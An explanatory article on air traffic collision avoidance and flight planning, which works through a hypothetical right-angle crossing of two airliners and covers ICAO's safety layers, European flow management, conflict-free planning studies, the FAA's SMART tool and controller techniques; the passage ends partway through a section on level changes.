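# Collision avoidance and flight planning in air traffic management

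## Three layers that keep aircraft apart

Air traffic management keeps aircraft a safe distance apart while moving as many of them as the airspace and airports can handle. It includes route design, flight planning before departure, controllers' radio instructions, and onboard equipment that warns crews of an imminent collision. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), jets fly more than 75 million hours a year worldwide, eight times the figure for 1970, and mid-air collisions between jet transports occur about once every 650 million flight hours. At today's traffic levels, that is one collision every eight or nine years.

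Several safeguards together account for that rate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the rules for civil flying, divides the task into three layers: strategic conflict management, which is mostly planning; separation provision, which is mostly done by air traffic controllers; and collision avoidance, the last-resort manoeuvre. The division comes from ICAO's *ATM Operational Concept Document*, which a conference in Montreal endorsed in 2003 and ICAO published as the *Global Air Traffic Management Operational Concept* (2005). Engineers still start from these layers; for example, *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2* (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025) uses them to frame a NASA proposal for highly automated aircraft.

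Suppose two airliners are cruising at flight level 350, roughly 35,000 feet. Flight A is heading north-east and flight B south-east, so their tracks cross at a right angle. Each has a ground speed of 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. Flight A is 80 nautical miles short of the crossing point, and flight B is 84.

### Strategic conflict management

Planning can begin months ahead, when an airline draws up its schedule, and most of it ends when the aircraft takes off. ICAO allows it to continue in the air, especially on long flights, because "strategic" in the concept means only "in advance of tactical". Airspace designers, airlines and flow management staff do this planning. Flow management staff adjust departure times and routes so that no sector or airport receives more traffic than it can handle. Planners have schedules, weather forecasts, declared capacities and a planned trajectory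 for each flight, which gives the route, levels and times they expect it to follow.

Planning reduces the number of conflicts to a level controllers can handle, but it has no set distance in miles to maintain. One of its oldest tools, which Katz and colleagues give as their example, is the rule that eastbound aircraft fly at odd levels and westbound aircraft at even ones. The rule keeps opposite-direction traffic a thousand feet apart without anyone monitoring it. It does not separate flights A and B. North-east and south-east both count as eastbound and 35 is odd, so both crews have correctly chosen the same level.

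Wing and colleagues read ICAO's text as implying that planners could keep aircraft safely apart without any help from controllers, but would waste more and more airspace as demand grew. On that reading, the controller's layer exists for efficiency as much as for safety. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controller Associations (IFATCA) ruled out a planning-only system in *Conflict Management* (2003), its paper for the Montreal conference. Its reasons were that nobody can control the weather or always forecast it far enough ahead, and that crews abandon landings, the military hands back airspace early, and operators change their minds. For airliners, IFATCA's argument is the stronger one, because generous spacing can allow for a late departure but not for a thunderstorm on the route.

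### Separation provision

The separation minimum is the smallest distance controllers may allow between two aircraft. En route under radar, it is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and either one is enough. According to *Separation Standards*, the responsible authority may reduce the horizontal minimum to 3 miles where surveillance is good enough, and to 2.5 miles between aircraft lined up on the same final approach within 10 miles of the runway. It may also require more than 5 miles. The smaller minimums require an accurate, live picture of where each aircraft is, as IFATCA noted in *B.4.6 ATS 3.8 Radar Monitoring* (2026).

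A conflict is a predicted breach of the separation minimum, and a loss of separation is an actual breach. Recent research uses the same definitions, for example the 2026 paper *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*. ICAO defines a conflict more broadly, also counting terrain, weather, wake turbulence and closed airspace among the hazards.

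ICAO describes separation provision as a loop with four steps:

1. Detect a conflict from the present positions and predicted trajectories.
2. Work out a solution, and check that the new trajectory is itself free of conflicts.
3. Communicate the solution and start the change of trajectory.
4. Monitor the aircraft until they have passed at the required distance.

ICAO sets no fixed time horizon for the loop. It wants the horizon "extended as far as procedures and information permit", because an early correction can be a small one. In practice, the horizon is usually a matter of minutes for airliners in cruise. Someone must also be responsible for separation before any conflict arises, and ICAO calls that party the separator. Today the separator is normally the controller for flights under instrument rules, although under ICAO's concept the aircraft operator is the preferred separator wherever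 safety allows, an arrangement known as self-separation.

Wing and colleagues point out that controllers weigh both the state of each aircraft and its intent, meaning where the crew plans to go next. IFATCA objected strongly to the idea that controllers' work is "medium-term" collision avoidance. A controller who turns flight A away from flight B must not send it into a live firing range or upset the sequence of arrivals at an airport 200 miles away, whereas a last-minute avoidance manoeuvre addresses only the imminent threat.

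### The closest point of approach

Whether flights A and B are in conflict is a question of geometry. Let **r** be the position of flight B relative to flight A, and **v** the velocity of B relative to A. If neither aircraft turns, climbs or changes speed, their relative position after a time *t* is **r** + **v***t*, and the square of the distance between them is

$$|\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{v}t|^2 = |\mathbf{r}|^2 + 2t\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}) + t^2|\mathbf{v}|^2 .$$

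Plotted against time this is a parabola that opens upward. Its lowest point lies where the derivative, 2(**r**·**v**) + 2*t*|**v**|², equals zero. That gives the time to the closest point of approach and the distance there:

$$t = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad d = |\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{v}t| .$$

A negative *t* means the two aircraft have already passed each other. If **v** is zero, they are flying in parallel at the same speed, so the distance between them never changes and the formula is undefined.

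With the crossing point at the origin, one axis along A's track and the other along B's, flight A is at (−80, 0) and flight B is at (0, −84), so **r** = (80, −84). Their velocities are (8, 0) and (0, 8) miles a minute, so **v** = (−8, 8). Then **r**·**v** = −1,312 and |**v**|² = 128, which makes *t* 10.25 minutes. At that moment the relative position is (−2, −2). The aircraft are 2.8 nautical miles apart horizontally and at the same level, so they are in conflict.

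For two aircraft at equal speed on perpendicular tracks, *d* is the difference between their distances to the crossing point, divided by √2. To pass 5 miles apart, they need a difference of 7.1 miles, or 53 seconds of flying, but flights A and B differ by 30 seconds.

Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, use the same geometry for drones, where the minimum is more like 50 to 200 metres. (They subtract the velocities the other way round, which removes the minus sign.) They add a second quantity, the time at which the loss of separation begins:

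$$t_{\text{in}} = t - \frac{\sqrt{R^2-d^2}}{|\mathbf{v}|},$$

where *R* is the horizontal minimum. Their test for a conflict has two parts: *d* must be smaller than *R*, and *t*<sub>in</sub> must fall within the look-ahead time, the span over which the method predicts. For flights A and B the loss of separation begins 22 seconds before the closest point and ends 22 seconds after it.

| Time to closest point | Distance between A and B |
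|---|---|
| 10 min 15 s | 116 nautical miles |
| 5 min | 57 |
| 2 min | 23 |
| 1 min | 12 |
| 22 s | 5 (loss of separation begins) |
| 0 | 2.8 |

The calculation is state-based, meaning it uses only present position and velocity. Rahman and colleagues count this as a strength, because the answer stays valid for an aircraft that has strayed from its plan. But the calculation misses conflicts that a planned turn or climb will create, and it also predicts false ones. If flight B's planned route turns south 40 miles before the crossing point, the conflict in the table will never happen. An intent-based method, which also uses the planned trajectory, would account for the turn, provided the crew follows the plan.

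### Collision avoidance

On-board systems act mainly in the last minute before a possible collision, according to Katz and colleagues. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), and a newer family called ACAS X is its designated successor. The equipment interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio. It gets each aircraft's range from the delay of the reply, its altitude from the content of the reply, and a rather poor estimate of its bearing from the signal. From these it predicts the encounter and, if necessary, orders the crew to climb or descend. The inputs that Katz and colleagues list do not include the planned trajectory or the clearance, which is the controller's authorisation to fly a given route, level or heading.

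The crew carries out the manoeuvre and remains responsible for avoiding a collision. In a letter on these systems, ICAO (2022) quoted its Rules of the Air, under which nothing relieves the pilot-in-command of the duty to take whatever action "will best avert a collision".

TCAS also works to a much smaller distance than the separation minimums of 1,000 feet and 5 miles. In the encounter that Katz and colleagues work through, it chooses the mildest order that will produce a vertical miss of at least 400 feet.

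The on-board system has to be ready to act on a *predicted* collision, while the controller may still be trying to solve the same problem. ICAO's wording, that collision avoidance "must activate when the separation mode has been compromised", suggests that controllers work until the minimum is lost and the on-board system takes over at that moment. The table shows why the hand-over cannot be that simple. One minute from their closest point, flights A and B are still 12 miles apart and have not broken a minimum. If they had been on an exact collision course, they would have lost separation only 27 seconds before impact, and TCAS allows five of those seconds for the pilot to react.

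Dividing the layers by fixed times before a collision also has problems. Vinogradov, Minucci and Pollin (2019), in *Wireless communication for safe UAVs*, discuss a scheme for drones in which planning ends two minutes before a collision, separation runs from two minutes to 30 seconds, and avoidance covers the last 30 seconds. They object that the distances then depend entirely on speed. Two pigeon-sized racing drones flying head-on would have to start keeping clear of each other when they were between 4.4 and 17.7 kilometres apart.

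The same authors use "tactical deconfliction" to cover both separation and collision avoidance. Rahman and colleagues apply "tactical" to separation alone, and so does *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026), a paper on radio links between drones. ICAO calls separation provision "the tactical process" but also has a "tactical stage" of balancing demand against capacity, which belongs to planning. Because the meaning of "tactical" varies, the names of the layers are safer to use.

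### Independent, yet compatible

ICAO's concept covers collision avoidance in a single paragraph. It requires that collision avoidance and separation, "although independent, must be compatible", and it excludes collision avoidance systems from the calculation of how safe separation is. The ICAO Secretariat explained the paragraph phrase by phrase in a separate paper, *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003).

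Independent means that neither function needs the other to work. Any method of separation can fail, and a safeguard against that failure is worth little if the same fault disables both. The Secretariat therefore concluded that collision avoidance must not depend on components that controllers use for separation. Its example is a fault on the ground that forces a larger separation minimum. Suppose a degraded radar raises the minimum from 5 miles to 10. Two aircraft 6 miles apart are now too close, and the on-board systems must protect them while the controller moves them farther apart. The two functions may still exchange information, since the Secretariat expressly allows one layer to be "aware of the activities" of the other.

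Compatible means that one function must not interfere with the other. In particular, a controller who applies the minimum correctly should not set off collision avoidance alarms. IFATCA asked for more work on this because the risk of such alarms grows as minima shrink.

In practice, the on-board system is only partly independent of air traffic control. It does operate "independently of ground-based equipment", as defined in ICAO's procedures and reproduced in EASA's *ICAO PANS ATM Checklist* (2018), but both it and the controller's secondary radar rely on the other aircraft's transponder. If flight B's transponder fails, flight A's TCAS can no longer detect flight B, and the controller loses flight B's altitude and identity at the same time.

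Separation has to be safe enough without collision avoidance. Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight when only one of the two aircraft carries it. In theory, that gain could be used to let aircraft fly closer together until the total risk was back at its old level. The Secretariat rejected proposals of this kind, which would have offset the cost of the equipment by reducing separation standards. It held that collision avoidance counts towards the safety of the whole system, and that this benefit was enough to justify the cost. IFATCA agreed that minima should not rest on whether such systems are available. A minimum that is safe only because of TCAS would also leave no safety margin if TCAS failed.

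The ban on credit has a limited effect on ordinary air traffic control. Wing and colleagues observe that nobody has quantified the collision risk that remains after controllers have done their work, and that the aviation community accepts this risk. The ban matters most where engineers want to calculate a new minimum from the performance of their equipment, as Wing and colleagues propose for automated aircraft.

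### The link between planning and control

ICAO wants planning and separation to be closer together, not independent. Under its concept, a flight and the ground system agree on a trajectory from gate to gate, and every later manoeuvre updates that agreement. A controller could no longer give an open-ended vector, which is a heading that takes the aircraft off its planned route with no stated point of return.

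IFATCA supported the concept but warned about this part of it. It wrote that planning and tactical control already depend heavily on each other, in ways that are "often little understood". The new arrangements would add dependencies and tighten the coupling between components, so designers would have to make sure that the system stayed resilient. The paper offers no incident or measurement in support, and it comes from a professional body with an obvious stake in the controller's role. Still, the mechanism is real, as flights A and B show. If planners retime them to reach the crossing point 60 seconds apart, with flight A first, the aircraft will pass at 5.7 miles and there will be no conflict to solve. But 60 seconds is only 7 more than the necessary 53. A controller two sectors back who slows flight A slightly for an unrelated reason can use up that margin without knowing about flight B.

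## What a flight plan settles, and why it leaves conflicts

The times at which flights A and B reach their crossing point come from two flight plans, which two dispatchers wrote separately. A dispatcher chooses a flight's route and fuel load for the airline and files the plan with the authorities. *An Empirically grounded Agent Based simulator for the Air Traffic Management* (Gurtner, Bongiorno and colleagues, 2016) draws on interviews with dispatchers at Alitalia, whose operations centre then handled almost 700 flights a day. The dispatchers prepared plans about six hours ahead for long-haul flights and about two hours ahead for shorter ones. They compared the costs of different routes but did not know what other airlines intended.

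### Filing and checking

A conventional flight plan gives the aircraft type, the departure and destination airports, the time the aircraft should leave its stand, the cruising speed and level, the route, and the total flying time. The route is a list of airways and named points. The dispatcher normally doesn't give a time for each point, so somebody else has to calculate when the flight will reach a point where its route crosses another.

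The Network Manager, part of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, handles flight plans and flow management for more than 40 countries. *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025) describes the procedure. Airlines send their plans to one central system, which checks them against current data on airspace and routes. If a plan breaks a route restriction, the system rejects it and the dispatcher files again. EUROCONTROL also screens plans for blacklisted operators and conflicting call signs.

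The system uses an accepted plan to calculate a four-dimensional profile of where the aircraft should be, at what level, and when. It recalculates the profile whenever the airline reports a delay or a change. The flow management software keeps up to three versions of each flight. One holds the airline's request, another includes any delay or rerouting that flow managers have imposed, and the third follows the aircraft's actual progress. The system therefore has predicted crossing times for each flight before take-off, but none of the checks compares one flight's times with another's.

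ICAO's newer filing format, FF-ICE (Flight and Flow Information for a Collaborative Environment), improves the prediction of a flight's path. The airline can send its own calculated trajectory, with a level and a time at each point, along with the aircraft's expected take-off weight and its climb and descent performance, so a control centre no longer has to guess how steeply a heavy aircraft will climb. Each flight also has a unique identifier, and a dispatcher can submit a trial plan to learn of restrictions before filing the real one. However, each exchange covers only one flight, so it does not compare that flight's trajectory with another's, even when both are filed this way.

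### Conflicts that structure removes

Rule-makers and route designers prevent some conflicts by separating streams of traffic in advance. Assigning odd and even flight levels to opposite directions removes head-on conflicts, which develop fastest. Two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots close at 16 nautical miles a minute. However, the rule leaves aircraft flying the same way with fewer levels to share.

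In *Efficient Planning of Wind-Optimal Routes in North Atlantic Oceanic Airspace*, Rodionova and Sridhar (2017) of NASA's Ames Research Center measured the effect of the rule that eastbound and westbound flights use different levels. They simulated routes for the flights of July 2012. Most flights followed the rule, but 15 to 20 per cent of the conflicts involved aircraft flying in opposite directions. They then moved every flight that broke the rule, between 115 and 175 a day, up to the next level. Conflicts between eastbound and westbound flights disappeared, but the total rose by about 10 per cent. So many westbound flights ended up at level 360 that conflicts there almost doubled. This is still a good exchange for controllers because conflicts between aircraft flying in the same direction develop slowly. An aircraft that is 10 knots faster than the one ahead takes six minutes to gain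 one mile on it.

Fixed airways also keep traffic apart. Designers space parallel routes to keep their traffic separated, and they make routes cross at known points. Gurtner and colleagues simulated the airspace around Rome and gradually straightened the routes to test the effect of removing these fixed points. As the routes became straighter, the simulated controller had fewer conflicts to solve, but the remaining conflicts were scattered over the whole area. The simulation had no wind and gave every aircraft the same speed, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is plausible. Airways make conflicts easier to find, but they probably also create some that direct routes would avoid.

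Control centres publish a new set of roughly parallel tracks over the North Atlantic every day to suit the jet stream. The tracks run mainly westbound by day and eastbound at night. Aircraft on different tracks do not cross, and aircraft on the same track and level follow one another at similar speeds. The system dates from a time when controllers had no radar coverage of the ocean, and Rodionova and Sridhar give the traditional minimum separations as 60 miles and 10 minutes. Satellite tracking has since allowed smaller separations.

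None of this separates flights A and B, whose routes cross at the same level.

### Flow management counts flights

The Network Manager compares traffic with capacity at each busy sector or airport using a monitoring value, which Pierre defines as the agreed number of flights that may enter per rolling hour before anyone considers action. By default, the software counts expected entries over one-hour periods that start every 20 minutes (10:00 to 11:00, then 10:20 to 11:20, and so on).

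If the count is too high, staff first try to add capacity, for example by splitting a sector between two teams of controllers. They may also move flights to less busy routes or levels. If that is not enough, they impose a "regulation", which limits the rate of entry and holds flights on the ground.

Flights A and B add two to the count whether they cross 30 seconds or 30 minutes apart. Local flow managers can also look at occupancy, the number of aircraft inside the sector at a given moment. This is closer to what a controller has to deal with, but it is still a total. Flow management for airliners does not compare planned flights with each other before take-off, as traffic services for drones do.

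A regulation turns the count into take-off times. Pierre gives the example of a limit of 28 flights an hour for four hours. The software makes a list of 112 slots about two minutes apart and initially assigns flights to them in the order they are expected to reach the sector. It calculates a take-off time from each slot and sends it to the airline and the control tower two hours before the aircraft is due to leave its stand. After that, it checks every minute for an earlier slot. A flight that passes through several regulated sectors is given the longest of the delays, and the software forces it into the other sectors' lists with that delay.

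Slots two minutes apart don't ensure separation within a sector, because they apply to the moment of entry and aircraft enter at different places. Suppose the boundary lies 40 miles before the crossing point on flight A's track and 60 miles before it on flight B's. Flight B enters first and flight A follows two minutes later, as the slot list requires. From entry, flight A takes 5 minutes to reach the crossing point and flight B takes 7.5, so they arrive 30 seconds apart, in the same conflict as before.

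The software's tolerances also show that its purpose is to balance traffic. After takeoff, radar reports update an aircraft's profile, but according to Pierre the system normally recalculates only after a deviation of more than one minute, 400 feet in cruising level, or 10 miles to the side, which is twice the usual separation minimum.

### A margin of seven seconds

Let *g* be the gap in minutes between flights A and B at the crossing point. Their distances to the point differ by 8*g* miles, so by the rule for perpendicular tracks the miss distance is

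$$d = \frac{8g}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

The flights need a gap of 53 seconds, so if planners aim for 60, an error of more than 7 seconds in the wrong direction puts the flights back in conflict. Even if they take off exactly on time, an error of half a knot in average ground speed adds up to 7 seconds after two hours in the air.

Take-off times are much less exact. European law, as published on EUR-Lex, defines a departure slot as a calculated take-off time "with a time tolerance managed by the local ATS unit", usually the control tower. The aircraft may take off between 5 minutes before the assigned time and 10 minutes after it, according to ATC Network. This 15-minute window lets the tower fit the flight in among other departures, but it is nearly 130 times as long as the 7-second margin.

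A simple model shows how little the retiming achieves. Suppose that flights A and B each take off at a random moment in their windows, with every moment equally likely, and then fly exactly as planned. Let *x* be flight B's lateness minus flight A's, in minutes. The difference between two such times has the density (15 − |*x*|)/225, and there is a conflict if the actual gap, *g* + *x*, is less than 53 seconds (0.884 minutes) either way. The probability of a conflict is therefore

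$$P = \int_{-g-0.884}^{-g+0.884} \frac{15-|x|}{225}\,dx .$$

*P* is 11.3 per cent for the original gap of 30 seconds and 11.0 per cent for the planned gap of 60 seconds. The new plan removes the conflict on paper, but with ordinary slot tolerances it reduces the risk by about a third of a percentage point. Real departures may bunch around the assigned time, which would help, but the plan would be reliable only if they bunched within seconds of it.

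Planners could instead leave enough room for the whole window. The two flights might drift 15 minutes towards each other, so the planned gap would have to be 15 minutes and 53 seconds. If both left on time, they would pass 90 miles apart. Wing and colleagues expected separation by planning alone to waste airspace in this way.

Many flights have no slot, and departures in general vary by minutes. EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report February 2026* (2026) put departure punctuality for that month at 74.7 per cent, where a flight is usually counted as punctual if it leaves within 15 minutes of schedule. Flow management alone caused 690,000 minutes of delay. Lateness against the schedule overstates the error in the plan, because airlines can report a delay and have the system move the whole profile. But a plan can also stay active when no delay has been reported. If radar in a covered area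 does not pick up a flight that should be airborne, Pierre explains, the software shifts its profile by 5 minutes up to three times, and suspends the plan only after 17 minutes.

### Removing the conflicts in advance

Computers can nevertheless find conflict-free plans for a whole day's traffic. Rodionova and Sridhar did so for 30 days over the North Atlantic, with 1,000 to 1,200 flights a day. They gave each flight the best route for the forecast wind, which can save up to 10 per cent of the fuel on a long crossing. But these routes lie close together. Without changes, they produced an average of 400 to 600 conflicts a day, even with reduced separation minima of 30 miles, 3 minutes and 1,000 feet.

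Their software could change two things about each flight *f*. It could delay the departure by *d<sub>f</sub>*, a whole number of minutes from 0 to 30, and it could bend the route smoothly to one side by an amount *b<sub>f</sub>* between −1 and 1. A separate limit controlled how much the bend could stretch the route. With *N* flights, the task was to find

$$\min_z C(z), \qquad z = (d_1, b_1, \ldots, d_N, b_N),$$

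where *C* counts the pairs of trajectory points that lie too close together in space and time. With 1,000 flights there are 31<sup>1000</sup> combinations of delays alone, so the software could not try them all. It used simulated annealing, a method of random search that takes its name from the slow cooling of metals:

1. Start with the wind-optimal routes and count the conflicts.
2. Change the delay or the bend of a few flights at random, and count again.
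3. Keep the change if it helps. Sometimes keep a harmful one too, so that the search does not get stuck.
4. Lower the chance of accepting harmful changes as the search goes on, and stop when no conflict remains or the computing allowance runs out.

| Planning day (UTC) and stretch limit | Conflicts left in 30 days | Mean increase in cruising time | Flights delayed | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
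| Midnight to midnight, 2% | 0 | 1.11% | 31% | 4.9 min |
| Midnight to midnight, 1% | 11 | 0.63% | 32% | 5.1 min |
| 21:00 to 21:00, 1% | 0 | 0.75% | 33% | 5.1 min |
| 21:00 to 21:00, 0.5% | 0 | 0.45% | 34% | 5.3 min |

The change of planning day mattered because the software could not alter flights that had left the day before. At midnight, many of those flights were on their way to Europe and new departures had to avoid them, whereas the ocean was much emptier at 21:00. For the successful cases in the table, the search took less than a minute on average.

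When the researchers made the software minimise delay and cruising time as well as conflicts, the mean increase in cruising time fell below 0.1 per cent, but between two and eight conflicts remained over the month. They did not regard these few as critical, because controllers would have to solve some conflicts anyway. Wind forecasts are never quite right, and when the researchers tested conflict-free plans against the actual winds, new conflicts appeared.

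The method also depends heavily on adjusting departure times. In earlier work, bending the routes without delaying any departures resolved only about half of the conflicts. Rodionova and Sridhar found the same weakness in a version that planned only two hours ahead. Many aircraft were already airborne, so the software could delay only 12 or 13 per cent of flights, and the average delay rose to about 20 minutes. Even with a stretch limit of 5 per cent, some conflicts remained on at least 11 of the 30 days, though fewer than 1 per cent of the original number. Planning earlier leaves more departures to adjust, but it relies on older forecasts and on take-offs that have yet to happen.

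Gurtner and colleagues removed conflicts from flight plans by changing only departure times. Their simulator was developed under SESAR, the European Union's research programme for air traffic management, which envisaged that flights would one day leave with conflict-free plans. One module shifts the departures in a day's plans by brute force until no conflict remains. The researchers applied it to real plans for the Rome area on 6 May 2010 and found that the pattern of departures over the day barely changed. They inferred that airlines could accept such a scheme without disrupting their business.

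The number of departures in each hour can stay the same while individual flights move to different times. Those changes matter to an airline because each flight has passengers with connections and a crew with limited hours. A stable hourly pattern also doesn't show that the plan will still work after a late departure.

Using the same simulator, researchers also counted possible conflicts in the flight plans, meaning places where two flights would pass within 5 miles of the same spot less than five minutes apart. They then added random errors to departure times and counted the conflicts that the simulated controller had to solve. Nearly straight routes had fewer conflicts overall but were more sensitive to changes to the plan, with each additional possible conflict leading to about five times as much extra work as on less direct routes.

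### Trajectory contracts

One way to address aircraft not flying their plans exactly is to make the plans binding. ICAO's *Scenarios for the Global Air Traffic Management Concept*, submitted to the 2003 conference in Montreal, describes imagined flights in 2025. In these scenarios, the gate-to-gate agreement of ICAO's concept becomes a "trajectory contract" between the airline and the air traffic provider. They negotiate it six months before the flight, adjust it a week before, and settle a conflict-free trajectory on the day.

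One of the imagined flights is due to land at 04:45. Storms force a detour that adds 4 minutes, and the controller asks the pilot to speed up from Mach 0.81 to 0.83, which recovers 2 minutes. The aircraft lands at 04:47, a time assigned to another airline's flight, which lands 2 minutes early instead. The ground crew agree to turn the aircraft round in 85 minutes rather than 90. ICAO counted this contract as kept because its terms allow such changes. On the next leg, congestion in a sector delays take-off by 5 minutes, and the air traffic provider has then broken the contract.

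Contracts of this kind would make arrival times more dependable, but they would not keep flights A and B apart. They specify times in minutes, and the adjustments that protect the landing time change when a flight reaches each crossing point on the way. If flight B increased its speed from Mach 0.81 to 0.83 ten minutes before the crossing point, it would arrive there roughly 15 seconds early, about twice the margin. Someone would have to check the new trajectory against all the others. ICAO's scenarios assume that an unspecified "component of the ATM system" will do this. Proposals to reserve a conflict-free tube of airspace for each flight face a similar difficulty.

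European flow management in 2025 had only loose versions of the contract. Pierre describes "target times" at which a flight should pass a particular point. The airport or control centre that sets a target time must update the Network Manager if it changes by 15 minutes or more before take-off, or by 5 minutes or more in the air. These targets help to smooth arrivals at a busy airport, but they are too loose to space two aircraft at a crossing.

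### SMART in the United States

The newest large planning system has the same limits. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, began using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) on 21 September 2026. The software company Air Space Intelligence supplies it under a 12-year, $875 million contract. According to the contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (FAA, 2026), SMART is part of a wider replacement for the software at the FAA's national command centre.

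*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART draws on about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. The software uses AI to predict where congestion will build up and recommends departure times and routes that would relieve it. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the results and forward recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre sends them to individual control facilities, where local managers decide whether to act.

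The FAA describes the system as a way to find "conflicts" before they occur, but it mostly means scheduling conflicts rather than predicted breaches of the separation minimum. In the June announcement, the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, spoke of "thousands of scheduling conflicts" that end up as delays. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes the system as a planning layer and leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. If SMART recommended that flight B leave three minutes late to avoid a crowded sector, its crossing with flight A might become safer or more dangerous, so the controller on duty would still have to check it.

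The FAA first used SMART in the airspace around Washington's Reagan and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington. On 10 November it announced that it was extending the system to all 22 en route control centres. It said SMART had by then helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel. The total is 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons in seven weeks. The savings are useful for those flights, but fewer than four reroutes a day are weak evidence of how the system will perform nationwide or whether it relieves controllers.

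In *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*, Daleo (2026) quotes the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, as saying it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of SMART. But major airlines had taken an active part and largely supported the programme. Rose (2026) reports in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that other critics argued SMART would not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control.

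On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress wrote to the FAA and the transport secretary. They asked the agency to suspend the Washington rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluations, staff training and oversight. They also wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards SMART would have to meet before going nationwide. The FAA announced the extension 50 days after the launch, and Ryan noted that its statement did not address the questions about testing and training.

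The lawmakers have the stronger argument. A poor recommendation from SMART could send more aircraft into a sector than its controllers can comfortably handle, even though SMART issues no clearances and several people can reject its advice before it affects a flight. Also, 50 days is too short for a 90-day evaluation.

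## How controllers resolve a conflict and return the flight to its route

Planning leaves flights A and B to the controllers of the sector where their routes cross. Two people usually share that work. The planning controller telephones neighbouring sectors about flights about to enter or leave, and the executive controller talks to the aircraft. According to *Executive and Planner Controller* in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, the planner's job is to prevent surprises for the executive. The two normally have equal authority, and each watches the other's work for mistakes.

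### Before the flight enters

In an example from SKYbrary, a flight is about to enter a sector at level 320, and its crew want to cruise at level 400. The planner controller sees that another aircraft at 400 will leave the sector at the same point, and sets an exit level of 380 instead. On its way up, the flight would cross the path of a third aircraft at 360, so the planner advises the executive controller to clear the flight only to 340 at first.

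Once the flight is in the sector, the executive notices that it is climbing quickly. The executive checks that the crew can keep up the rate, then clears the flight to 380, above the crossing aircraft. The planner telephones the next sector, which agrees to a direct route that separates the flight from the traffic at 400, and the crew get the level they wanted. The planner's first solution was cautious, and the executive improved on it once he or she had better information.

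The planner could resolve the conflict between flights A and B in the same way, by asking the previous sector to send flight B in at a different level. If it is too late for that, or if the other level is full, the conflict passes to the executive.

### Finding the conflict

Controllers find many conflicts by eye. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* recommends a structured scan of every flight that is or soon will be under their control, and notes that fixed routes help because they cross at known hotspots. To judge a crossing, a controller can estimate how far the second aircraft will be from the crossing point when the first reaches it. For flights A and B, that distance is 4 miles.

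The distance continues to shrink after the first aircraft has passed the crossing point. If both fly at the same speed and their tracks meet at an angle α, then a distance *D* at the crossing point becomes

$$d = D\cos(\alpha/2)$$

at the closest point. At a right angle, this gives the 7.1 miles that flights A and B need at the crossing. SKYbrary's *Vectoring Geometry* gives 10 miles for tracks at 120 degrees and 20 miles for tracks at 150, where the aircraft are nearly head-on. Its figures for shallow angles, such as 6.3 miles at 60 degrees, are slightly more cautious than the formula, which gives 5.8.

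A medium-term conflict probe automates the search for conflicts. The software predicts each flight's trajectory from its intended path, compares the trajectories, and warns the planner about any two aircraft that may come too close. SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* (2025) gives the look-ahead time as up to 20 minutes. The software updates its predictions when a controller enters a change or radar shows that an aircraft has deviated from its predicted trajectory.

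The threshold for a warning can be set above 5 miles because the predictions are uncertain. If the software has flight B's ground speed wrong by 5 knots, its prediction of the flight's position will be off by 1.7 miles after 20 minutes. At a right-angled crossing, that changes the miss distance by 1.2 miles, enough to turn a predicted 6 miles into 4.8. A higher threshold catches more of these cases but also produces more warnings about aircraft that would have passed safely.

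The probe can also point out aircraft that will stay separated but are in each other's way, for example when one crew asks for a level that the other aircraft is blocking. When the probe reports a conflict, the planner can leave it alone, expecting it to disappear, change the conditions under which a flight enters or leaves the sector, or pass the conflict to the executive.

A "what-if" function lets a controller test a new trajectory before issuing it. SKYbrary's *Probe (What-if) Controller Tool* notes that some versions can test only level changes, and that the screen becomes cluttered if both the old and the new trajectory have several conflicts. Some executive controllers also have a tactical tool that checks clearances up to about 8 minutes ahead.

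These tools took a long time to reach control rooms. EUROCONTROL wrote requirements for the probe in 1998 and ran simulations in 1999 and 2000, but field trials showed that it needed more work. From 2005 to 2012, a European programme helped control centres develop and install such tools.

### Choosing a manoeuvre

A change of level is often the easiest solution, according to the level-change article in SKYbrary's *Basic Controller Techniques* (2025). It works quickly, and the aircraft keeps navigating for itself along its planned route. Flight B could descend to level 340, let flight A pass a thousand feet above it, and climb back. Level 340 is meant for westbound traffic, but flight B would need it for only a few minutes.

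If the two routes merged instead of crossing, flight B would have to stay at its new level for much longer. SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* says that such conflicts therefore normally need a change of at least 2,000 feet, to a level designated for the flight's direction. A level change may be impossible because other traffic is in the way or the aircraft cannot climb. In a sector that covers only a few levels, the controller usually has to call the sector above or below to make the change.

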